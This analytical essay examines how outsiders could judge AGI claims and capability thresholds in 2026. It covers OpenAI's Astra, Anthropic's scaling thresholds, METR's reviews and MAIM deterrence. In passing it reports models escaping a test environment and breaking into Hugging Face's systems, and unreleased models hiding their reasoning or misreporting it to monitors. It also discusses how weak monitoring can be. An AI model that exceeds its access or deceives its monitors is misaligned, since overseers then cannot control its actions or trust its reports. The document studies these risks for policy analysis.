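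Blaise Agüera y Arcas published his conclusion in 2023, before Astra. He argues that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains an open-ended range of other abilities. Brain injuries can take away a person's speech while leaving their ability to do mathematics or play chess intact, but he sees no such separation in language models. Joscha Bach objects to how much training text the systems need, and a higher score would not change his mind. He also thinks that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would not need huge amounts of computing power to answer a simple question.

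Better data on Astra could therefore change Marcus's mind, and perhaps Goertzel's, but would make little difference to Agüera y Arcas or Bach. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales made a testable prediction when he told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra could do everything an eight-year-old can.

Huxiu treats the disagreement as evidence that AGI had not arrived, reasoning that AGI's arrival would have ended the argument. That does not follow, because Agüera y Arcas and Bach could still disagree about a much stronger system, just as people argued over what to call India's 1974 nuclear explosion without doubting that it had happened.

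### A stronger model that nobody outside could see

On 8 September OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The problem is whether smooth motion in three dimensions can ever break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It had been open for roughly 90 years and carried a $1 million prize. The answer given in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) is that smooth motion can break down.

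OpenAI found the proof using a more capable internal model rather than Astra, with roughly 10,000 agents working in parallel, according to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*. The agents finished on 5 September after about 88 hours. Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, according to OpenAI's timeline in Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*.

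On 10 September, the AGI Society still described the proof as subject to independent scrutiny, but the Lean check leaves little doubt that it is correct. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the problem has been solved and that the result is controversial. The controversy Willison describes is about credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had used AI to work on related problems for almost a year and had made a breakthrough in August. Buckmaster says that OpenAI began its own attempt only after information about their work reached it.

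Counting back 88 hours from 5 September puts the agents' start on 1 or 2 September. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, a stronger model was already working on the problem. Experts then spent several days debating whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI, although it was no longer OpenAI's best model. An outsider who assessed only the public product would have underestimated the company's capabilities.

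The proof also raises the question of what should count as the AI. The AGI Society correctly points out that Astra does not gain an ability because another OpenAI system has it. But a company can give each task to whichever of its models does it best. Suppose one model proves theorems, another operates software and a third designs experiments, and none is general by itself. A grader who examined them one at a time would find no AGI, but a rival government would still have to plan for what the company could do with all three.

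### Why companies announce and why they keep quiet

Huang had the most obvious reason to announce AGI, because his company, Nvidia, sells the chips. Astra was an advertisement for Nvidia's hardware, and the 400,000 chips in his post were future sales. According to The Next Web, Nvidia also held $99 billion in shares of its own customers, so it could benefit as both a seller and an investor if people believed AGI had arrived. Crusoe, whose chief executive prompted the post, had been raising about $3 billion.

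OpenAI was preparing to list its shares, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* notes. A company that investors believe has reached AGI can ask a higher price for its shares, recruit researchers who want to work on the best models, and sell to businesses afraid of falling behind. Predictions of AGI had already helped justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on computing and energy by early 2025, according to Fortune (2025). In China, *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) treats announcements of AGI as a way to influence investors and markets.

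Companies also have good reasons not to announce AGI. An announcement may lead politicians to regulate the company as if it had built AGI. Foreign intelligence services may try harder to steal the model. A lawyer could quote the announcement in court, as Musk's lawyers quoted Microsoft's researchers on GPT-4, and ask why a company that thought its product matched human judgment did not take more care with it. OpenAI had a particular reason for caution, because in July its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Siegler also thought announcing AGI would worsen the public backlash against AI.

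The speakers' positions fit these pressures fairly well. Huang made the boldest claim and did not have to answer for Astra's behaviour, while Brockman, who did, hedged. OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the day of Huang's post. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. Altman reposted the essay and called it important.

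Huang may still have been right, but he had something to sell, and he would have had much the same reason to post if Astra had been somewhat worse.

### What a rival government could learn from a claim

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by sending it and the listener cannot check it. The listener can still learn from such a message when both want the same outcome. But a rival learns little from it, because the speaker might say it even if it were false.

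A simple calculation shows how little. Suppose a foreign analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a laboratory has AGI. The analyst also thinks that a laboratory with AGI would announce it 60 per cent of the time, and that one without AGI would claim to have it 50 per cent of the time. After an announcement, the probability that the laboratory has AGI is

(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 23 per cent.

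If the laboratory says nothing, the probability falls to about 17 per cent. Neither result should change a government's policy.

Physical evidence of a nuclear test is stronger because a false alarm is so unlikely. If monitors would find the right mix of fission products 90 per cent of the time after a real test, and 1 per cent of the time otherwise, finding it raises the same starting estimate of 20 per cent to about 96 per cent. The numbers in both examples are invented, but the results differ because of how often the evidence would appear if the claim were false.

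The Navier–Stokes proof was much closer to physical evidence than anything Brockman or Huang said. Only a laboratory with a very strong mathematical system or very strong mathematicians could have produced it, and any government could run the Lean check without trusting OpenAI. But governments would still have to rely on OpenAI's account of how much the AI had done alone. The proof also does not show whether the same system could run a factory or plan a military campaign, and it did not become public until three days after the agents had finished.

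A claim that hurts the speaker's interests deserves more weight than one that helps them. Pachocki's call for caution is an example, since OpenAI could lose its lead in a slowdown. But Fortune reports that some academics suspect even warnings about the dangers of AGI are partly a way to attract attention, so an analyst could not accept these warnings without question either.

Rivals react to weak signals when the stakes are high enough. OpenAI began working on the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. It set thousands of agents to work within about a day. If the rumours had been false, OpenAI would have wasted some computing time, but a government that responded as quickly to a rumour about AGI could do far more damage.

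The United States government was in a better position to assess Astra than any foreign government. OpenAI had submitted the model to it for review before the release, so it may have had test results when other governments had only press reports. The review took place under a voluntary agreement whose terms are not public. When Forlini asked for details, Brockman declined to give them, saying he did not want to misstate how the process worked.

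### What changed afterwards

Share price movements did not clearly reflect a belief that AGI had arrived. US markets reopened on Tuesday 8 September after a long weekend. CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies, rose 15 per cent and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, rose 2 per cent, while Nvidia fell 2 per cent. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that investors were rewarding the companies most exposed to OpenAI because Astra had put it back in the lead. OpenAI also published the Navier–Stokes proof that day, so the effect of Huang's post on prices cannot be separated from that of the proof.

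The economist Basil Halperin prefers to look at real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. If people expect AI to make the economy grow much faster, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which should raise rates. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates, so growth of 10 per cent would mean real rates of around 10 per cent. Real rates had risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra's release added little to them. A study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi even found that long-term US government bond yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a point around major model releases.

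This is decent evidence that investors did not expect explosive economic growth, but poor evidence about what Astra could do. Investors know no more about unreleased models than anyone else, and a system that was very good at breaking into networks might not raise growth at all.

No AI had yet met Huang's definition from March. Luria called a billion-dollar business run by an AI agent alone "a hypothetical". An AI-run shop in San Francisco had lost $62,000 in its first four months, according to Huxiu, after the AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave too readily.

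No regulator certifies AGI, so no official had to accept or reject the claims. OpenAI restricted who could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities and gave ordinary customers a version that refuses such tasks. It did so because it had found that Astra could discover and exploit unknown security flaws without human oversight. OpenAI would presumably have made the same decision if Brockman had never mentioned AGI.

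## Narrower capability thresholds that companies declare crossed

Narayanan and Kapoor had expected declarations like Brockman's to change very little. In a 2025 essay for AI Snake Oil, they argued that AGI is not a milestone, because a company that announces it gives businesses, governments and safety researchers nothing to act on.

They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose arrival was obvious and immediately important. They expect AGI's arrival to be neither, mainly because they separate capability from power. They define capability as what a system can do when someone sets it a task, and power as what it can change in the world, which depends on what people connect it to. They criticize Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI" for mixing the two. It starts with proving theorems and writing novels, then moves on to ordering materials and directing experiments, which a system can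 do only if somebody lets it.

If an AI's power depends on the permissions people give it, no level of capability automatically puts it beyond human control. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a problem for this argument, because OpenAI's models reached systems that nobody had meant to give them access to. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better containment would have stopped the models, but then safety depends on containment working every time.

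Narayanan and Kapoor also expect slow adoption to delay the effects of AI, as it did those of electricity and computing. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3 per cent. When a company releases a system, nobody can know whether it will transform the economy, so people could judge only in retrospect that it was AGI. They also think a government worried about a rival has less to fear than it supposes, because knowledge of how to build AI spreads quickly between countries. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, and thought how widely a country used AI would matter more than who built it first.

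### The exception for recursive self-improvement

In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that AI could speed up AI research without limit, but they allowed that they might be wrong and wanted early warning if AI began to do so. They said definitions of AGI would not provide that warning, since AGI could arrive long before or long after recursive self-improvement.

By November 2026 this concession had become a research programme. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, though they still think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. The first question on their agenda is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers, where AI has improved rapidly, and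 open-ended work. When they had AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests advanced AI models, thinks a real break is much more likely. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Narayanan, she worried that companies would use AI almost entirely to build better AI, so the outside world would see little until very late. Narayanan expected gradual effects on the rest of the world whatever happened inside the companies. Cotra then asked what he would think if outsiders could look inside and found AI systems working as team leaders, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. He said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. Much of their disagreement is therefore about facts, most of which the companies hold.

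METR got a partial look inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra works out how much AI must be helping if it is responsible for a doubling. She had not worked on the assessment or seen its confidential parts.

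Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the training methods, so their growth rates add. Suppose better methods normally supply half of the growth. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total growth to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times as much labour. She then raises her estimate to about 10 times, because researchers who have been working faster have already used up the easier ideas.

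If better models speed up research further, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is weakest where it assumes that faster researchers can always make up for scarce computing power. If they can't, they will end up waiting for experiments and the acceleration will level off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, sees no clear bottleneck, but notes that Anthropic had removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. METR also did not find what Cotra had described to Narayanan. It found that AI was still mostly helping people do research, with only early signs of more independent work.

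### Saying which change one means

Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, would stop using the word AGI in such arguments. She compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single point from far away but not from inside, where current systems are. She thinks people who expect AI to change everything should name the change and say what would cause it. Her suggestions include fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as a person, and self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need humans for energy or chips.

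Narrower milestones would prevent many misunderstandings, but they would not necessarily tell outsiders when one had been reached. Self-sufficient AI would be the easiest to observe because it would need power stations and chip factories, but a government that waited for those would be acting very late. Automated research would come earlier and happen mostly on a company's own computers, one task at a time. Narrower milestones can also move, just as "most economically valuable work" does. Cotra gives the example of a proposal to track the share of real software problems that AI solves, where the remaining problems would always be the ones AI could not solve.

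### Acting when nobody can rule out a danger

Several AI companies have written narrower capability thresholds into their safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Each threshold is a specific dangerous ability that triggers predefined safeguards.

Anthropic first applied its stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. The threshold for these safeguards was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one of Anthropic's trials, people who had the model's help in writing plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. The trial did not test whether they could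 make a weapon. Anthropic had clearly ruled out that any earlier model had crossed the threshold. It said it could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4, though it did not conclude that the model had crossed it.

That was enough to trigger the safeguards. Anthropic added filters to block dangerous answers about such weapons, and more than 100 security controls to make it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. The company could relax these protections if further tests showed the model was below the threshold.

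OpenAI did much the same on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, which could operate a web browser and carry out tasks by itself. As a precaution, the company treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which means it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. It trained the model to refuse risky requests and had automated monitors check its conversations.

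To make these decisions, the companies only had to notice that their evidence of safety had become too weak. They did not have to identify the moment when a model became dangerous. Adding protections at that point makes sense when they cost far less than the harm they would prevent. Suppose, to use invented figures, that filters cost $50 million and would avert $50 billion of harm if the model could help someone make a weapon. The filters are then worth having whenever the chance that it could is above 0.1 per cent. No test of a model's biological knowledge could reliably show that the chance was below 0.1 per cent rather than slightly above it.

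### When AI doubles the pace of AI research

According to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), until late 2025 the company's Responsible Scaling Policy had come into force mainly over dangerous misuse by people. The threshold for automated AI research is closer to what rival governments fear, and companies have defined it in very different ways. In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reached the "High" level if its effect was like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The "Critical" level required either a superhuman AI research scientist or a rate of progress, sustained for several months, at which a full generation of model improvement took a fifth as long as it did in 2024. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework referred to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but gave no number.

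The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company changed its threshold between its two risk reports of that year. As Cotra paraphrases it, the version in force since July requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress in capabilities at twice the best rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs. The policy is thus more cautious about the cause than about the speed, because a plausible link to automation is enough, but being unable to rule out a doubling is not.

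That difference mattered in August 2026. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Under the standard Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4, that statement would have triggered the threshold.

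The measurements METR worked with could not settle the matter either. Brinsa gives these figures:

| What was measured | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| One leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 times |
| Benchmark index, METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Judgment of most of the METR team in October | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
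| Staff's informal estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times |

The main benchmark result may exaggerate the speed-up, because it compares progress since October 2025 with an earlier period that may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the explanation and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the October increase to AI, but that figure was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves.

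In early November Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it filed an amendment saying it had done so. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the explanation that this was "based on what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, rather than on current models. The day before the amendment, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The date of 10 November therefore marks Anthropic's decision about a forecast, and need not correspond to any particular event inside the company.

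The filing is still better evidence than Huang's post about AGI, because a company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus. But companies also use prospectuses to list every risk that might later lead to a complaint, so Anthropic had a legal reason to declare a little early that the threshold had been met.

### What outside reviewers could establish

METR has reviewed Anthropic's judgments several times, on changing terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic rated this risk low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of its safeguards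 or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the confidential version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This check was limited because the reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and they described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. That is decent evidence of independence in this case, but a veto can also make reviewers more careful about what they write.

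METR's other reviews followed a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research, but said that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR was reassured by its own tests and by the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It also warned that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. The July threshold partly addresses this omission.

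METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, again accepted that the risk had been low but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. If so, Anthropic declared the crossing about four months late. Outside checking worked in the sense that METR disagreed publicly and Anthropic announced its new determination five days later, though the review may not have been the reason.

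For the acceleration study, METR had far better access, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore had to trust METR on much of the reasoning behind its conclusion.

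### What rival states could borrow

Under a precautionary rule, two governments would not have to argue about exactly when AGI arrived. Each could agree to tighten security, notify the other or admit inspectors once it could no longer show that its systems were below a threshold. A false alarm would then do little harm, as is the case under the October 2025 contract between Microsoft and OpenAI.

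But whether the rule works depends on who has to supply the evidence. Anthropic knew more about Claude Opus 4 than anyone else did, so its failure to rule out a danger was evidence about the model. A foreign government that cannot examine a rival's unreleased systems can almost never rule anything out, mostly because it lacks access. If it acted whenever it was unsure, it would have to act almost constantly, whatever the rival's systems could do.

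States would also find it hard to accept a rule that the other side could rewrite. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complains that the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance of safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei has a point, since the research threshold of early 2026 needed correcting within months. Anthropic is also fairly open about its revisions, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives goals it has completed or "meaningfully modified". But Anthropic can change its policy without anyone's consent, while a government that relaxed a shared threshold just as its own laboratories approached it would appear to be cheating.

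Inspectors working on METR's terms would also have to accept redactions, and a government facing a military rival would have even more reason than Anthropic to insist on them. The inspectors might correctly report that research was moving 1.97 times as fast as before, just under a limit of two, but be unable to show the rival why the figure was not 2.1.

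## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and the need for a visible trigger

A country whose AI automated AI research might gain a lead that no other country could close. In "Superintelligence Strategy", published in March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if any state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project, and that the prospect of sabotage could discourage such bids. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety and also led the work on the ten-domain definition of AGI. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

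In its simplest form, MAIM needs no treaty, panel or inspectors, but each state still has to recognise a bid for dominance in time to stop it.

### The threat and the escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that alone had superintelligence could design new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even find a way to disable other countries' nuclear arsenals. They compare the imbalance to the one between the Conquistadors and the Aztecs. Other states could put little trust in a promise to use the system peacefully, because nobody could enforce it afterwards. If the state lost control of the system, everyone else would be in danger too. A government that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would therefore feel threatened whether or not it expected the rival to keep control, and might prefer sabotage to waiting.

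TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* gives an example of how Mutual Assured AI Malfunction might work. The United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, and China or Russia might threaten American ones if the United States came close to superintelligence first. Russia has little chance of building it first. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the think-tank researcher Oscar Delaney suggests that this may give Russia more reason than China to attack.

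States would start with mild attacks and move to harsher ones if the rival carried on. Hackers might quietly degrade a training run so that the model came out worse. Open cyberattacks on data centres could follow, then physical attacks on the same sites, and finally attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call this sequence an escalation ladder. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that the ladder gives the target a chance to back down before anyone fires a missile. The attacker can also find out whether a milder attack is enough. Delaney's version goes higher than most, up to nuclear explosions in the upper atmosphere that would destroy electronics across the United States.

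Because climbing this escalation ladder could start a war, Hendrycks and colleagues add measures to make deterrence more stable. Rivals would explain in advance which steps they might take and what would provoke them. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few civilians. They would learn to tell dangerous projects from ordinary services, so that nobody attacked a data centre only running chatbots. Eventually they would accept inspections, some carried out with the help of AI.

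They also advise states not to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation. MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage, so it cannot deter a state whose project is impossible to sabotage. Delaney points out that, in practice, people who want MAIM to work should not want laboratories to reach the highest level of cybersecurity.

### Acting before the capability exists

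The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Neither could therefore gain by striking first. The trigger for retaliation was an attack, which the victim could hardly miss. A government could also badly misjudge the size of its enemy's arsenal and still deter an attack, provided enough of its own weapons would survive to strike back.

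Under MAIM, states act before a rival has the capability they fear. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that this differs from MAD and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They think critics are wrong to test MAIM against the conditions for MAD. Sabotage itself stops the project, so MAIM does not depend on retaliation. The victim also does not need to know who was responsible, because a project that keeps being sabotaged is a bad investment either way.

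The RAND analyst Michael Mazarr replies in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that mutual assured destruction kept the nuclear peace stable because a first strike could not succeed, whereas MAIM relies on first strikes for enforcement.

Acting early also requires much better intelligence than retaliation does. A state that retaliates has to know who attacked it, while a state that carries out a MAIM threat has to know what its rival would have achieved if left alone. The comparison with Iran makes this look easier than it is. For years international inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium and measure how far Iran had enriched it, but an AI laboratory contains no substance with a known relationship to superintelligence.

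### What an attacker would have to know

An attacker would have to find the right project, judge how close it was to superintelligence, and work out what it was for.

Finding the project is hard because there are many candidates. In 2025 at least a dozen American laboratories were developing advanced models, some at several sites, and a laboratory's most advanced model may be unknown to the public.

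MIRI explains that even developers find it hard to judge how close a project is, because they cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a narrow task such as finding software flaws. A model may also become much more capable after training, when engineers give it better tools, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 later showed. A foreign government must make the same judgment from a distance, perhaps from intercepted conversations in which the developers themselves are guessing.

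The purpose of a project may be harder still to establish. A rival that knew everything a system could do would still not know what its owners intended. A data centre that trains a customer-service model could train one for weapons research on the same chips. A company might want AI researchers because they are cheaper than people, while its government wants the same system for military use. MIRI gives the example of AI that writes software by itself, which is acceptable as a product but might need little further work to produce a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal.

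### Arnold's four problems

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that the United States and China would often fail to observe each other's progress. The article is one of the most detailed criticisms of Hendrycks's proposal, and it appeared in AI Frontiers, where Hendrycks is editor-in-chief.

Arnold worries about two kinds of error. In a false positive, a state sees a threat that isn't there. American analysts might notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, when in fact it was preparing a nationwide cloud-computing service. In a false negative, a state misses a real threat, such as a powerful new model design. If a government responds to weaker signs, it will miss fewer real bids for dominance but attack more harmless projects. Waiting for stronger signs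 has the opposite effect, so only better evidence can reduce both errors at once.

The first of Arnold's four problems is that states may watch the wrong things. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise computing power, chips and data centres, though they also mention the professional activities of a rival's scientists. Arnold thinks new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data could matter just as much, and satellites cannot photograph those. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials, and training it took far less infrastructure than American competitors needed for comparable models. Two countries with the same number of chips could therefore be at very different stages, though data centres are still useful evidence because even a clever method needs hardware.

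AI might also advance too quickly for a rival to respond. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. No government could collect evidence, debate it and gradually escalate its sabotage in that time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the interval between automated research and superintelligence at months to years. That is long enough for a response only if the rival notices the start. METR thought Anthropic might have been four months late in declaring that it had crossed its research threshold. If the interval lasted a year, a similar delay would cut a third of the time available to a government relying on public declarations.

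AI development is also spread over many organisations and sites. Arnold thought that in 2025 China could spy on American AI development more easily than the United States could spy on China's, because security at American laboratories was lax and Chinese companies worked closely with a government that could watch for foreign spies. American analysts could learn something from the models that Chinese companies released openly, but those models did not show what the companies had kept back. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that AI could help with inspections once development became less centralised. Arnold objected that these tools did not yet exist and might arrive only after AI had passed the dangerous thresholds.

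Finally, spying can cause the conflict it is supposed to prevent. A spy who copies a laboratory's files to measure its progress has also stolen its methods, and the victim cannot tell which was the aim. The victim may respond with more secrecy, or with false information that makes its progress look slower. Either would leave the other side less sure of what it sees. Arnold describes how this could lead to war even if neither side wanted one. Each side fears that the other suspects it of being close to superintelligence and is about to attack, which gives it a reason to attack first.

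### The RAND critique

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected to the original paper in the month it was published, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They concluded that intelligence about a rival's AI would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there would be no obvious threshold for attacking. They expected "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" as each side watched the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

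They also doubted that the threat would deter anyone. A state that gives in to MAIM by stopping its programme loses it for certain, whereas one that carries on loses it only if the sabotage works. Unless the attack does additional damage, carrying on is therefore at least as good as giving in. A state might even reach superintelligence before the attack came and use it to prevent the attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja have a reasonable answer to part of this. They would tie the most serious threats to especially dangerous methods, such as letting AI develop its own successors without human involvement. A state that gave in could keep most of its AI industry and choose slower methods, so it would lose much less than Rehman and colleagues assume. But this works only if the attacker can see that the rival has switched to a slower method, because otherwise the rival could give in and still be attacked.

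Critics also question how much sabotage could achieve. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. MIRI notes that developers who discover tampering can restore an earlier saved copy of the model. Even the Stuxnet worm, a famous cyberattack on Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's essay draws on, sabotage slowed both sides but never stopped either. On the other side, Delaney writes that computing power is concentrated in a few places, and that a credible claim to have planted hidden code could make a government afraid to use its own models.

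Delaney gives a rough probability for each step of the argument, for the case in which the United States leads and China considers attacking. He sees a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he sees a 60 per cent chance that it would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. These are one analyst's guesses, but 25 per cent is high enough that governments should take the possibility seriously even if they reject MAIM as a policy.

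Some of the criticisms assume different futures. Arnold fears that progress could be too fast to observe. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country complete dominance. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that one country would get very far ahead, because a rival could steal its models. If they and Mazarr are right, a missed signal matters less. MAIM best fits a future between these extremes, in which progress is fast enough to frighten rivals but slow enough for them to respond.

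Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", includes formal promises between countries not to attack each other's AI and heavy investment in resilience against many kinds of AI threat. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for a more resilient AI industry instead of an all-out race. One advantage over MAIM is that a country can strengthen its power grid and computer networks without knowing when a rival will reach superintelligence. But Mazarr would also hide, disperse and harden AI facilities, which would make them safer from attack and harder for a worried rival to assess.

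### What outsiders could see in late 2026

By November 2026, a foreign government had good reason to believe that the leading American AI companies had more capable models than they had released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies, who said that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and that these were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. The models did not yet far surpass people in virtually every field.

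Some results from these models were public. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Like OpenAI's proof on fluid motion in September, this showed that an extraordinary system existed but revealed little about what else it could do. Mills's report gives no measurements either, so an analyst who read it would know there was a gap between public and private models but would have to guess its size.

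The report also gives some support to Hendrycks and Khoja's 2025 claim that security at most laboratories was "remarkably lax". If more than two dozen people were willing to describe internal debates to a reporter, a foreign intelligence service with hackers and money could probably find out much more. Newspaper reports show only the minimum that rival governments know.

Even a spy who stole every internal report might be misled, because the developers do not fully understand their own models and the reports would contain their mistakes. Mills's sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave false accounts of it to satisfy human monitors.

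Public releases may also become less informative. Staff and researchers were debating whether to keep future advanced models for internal use and sell only products based on them. Withholding the models might be safer for the public, but a rival government would lose one of its few chances to test a leading system for itself.

Companies can keep much about a discovery hidden even when they choose to announce it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They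 withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries.

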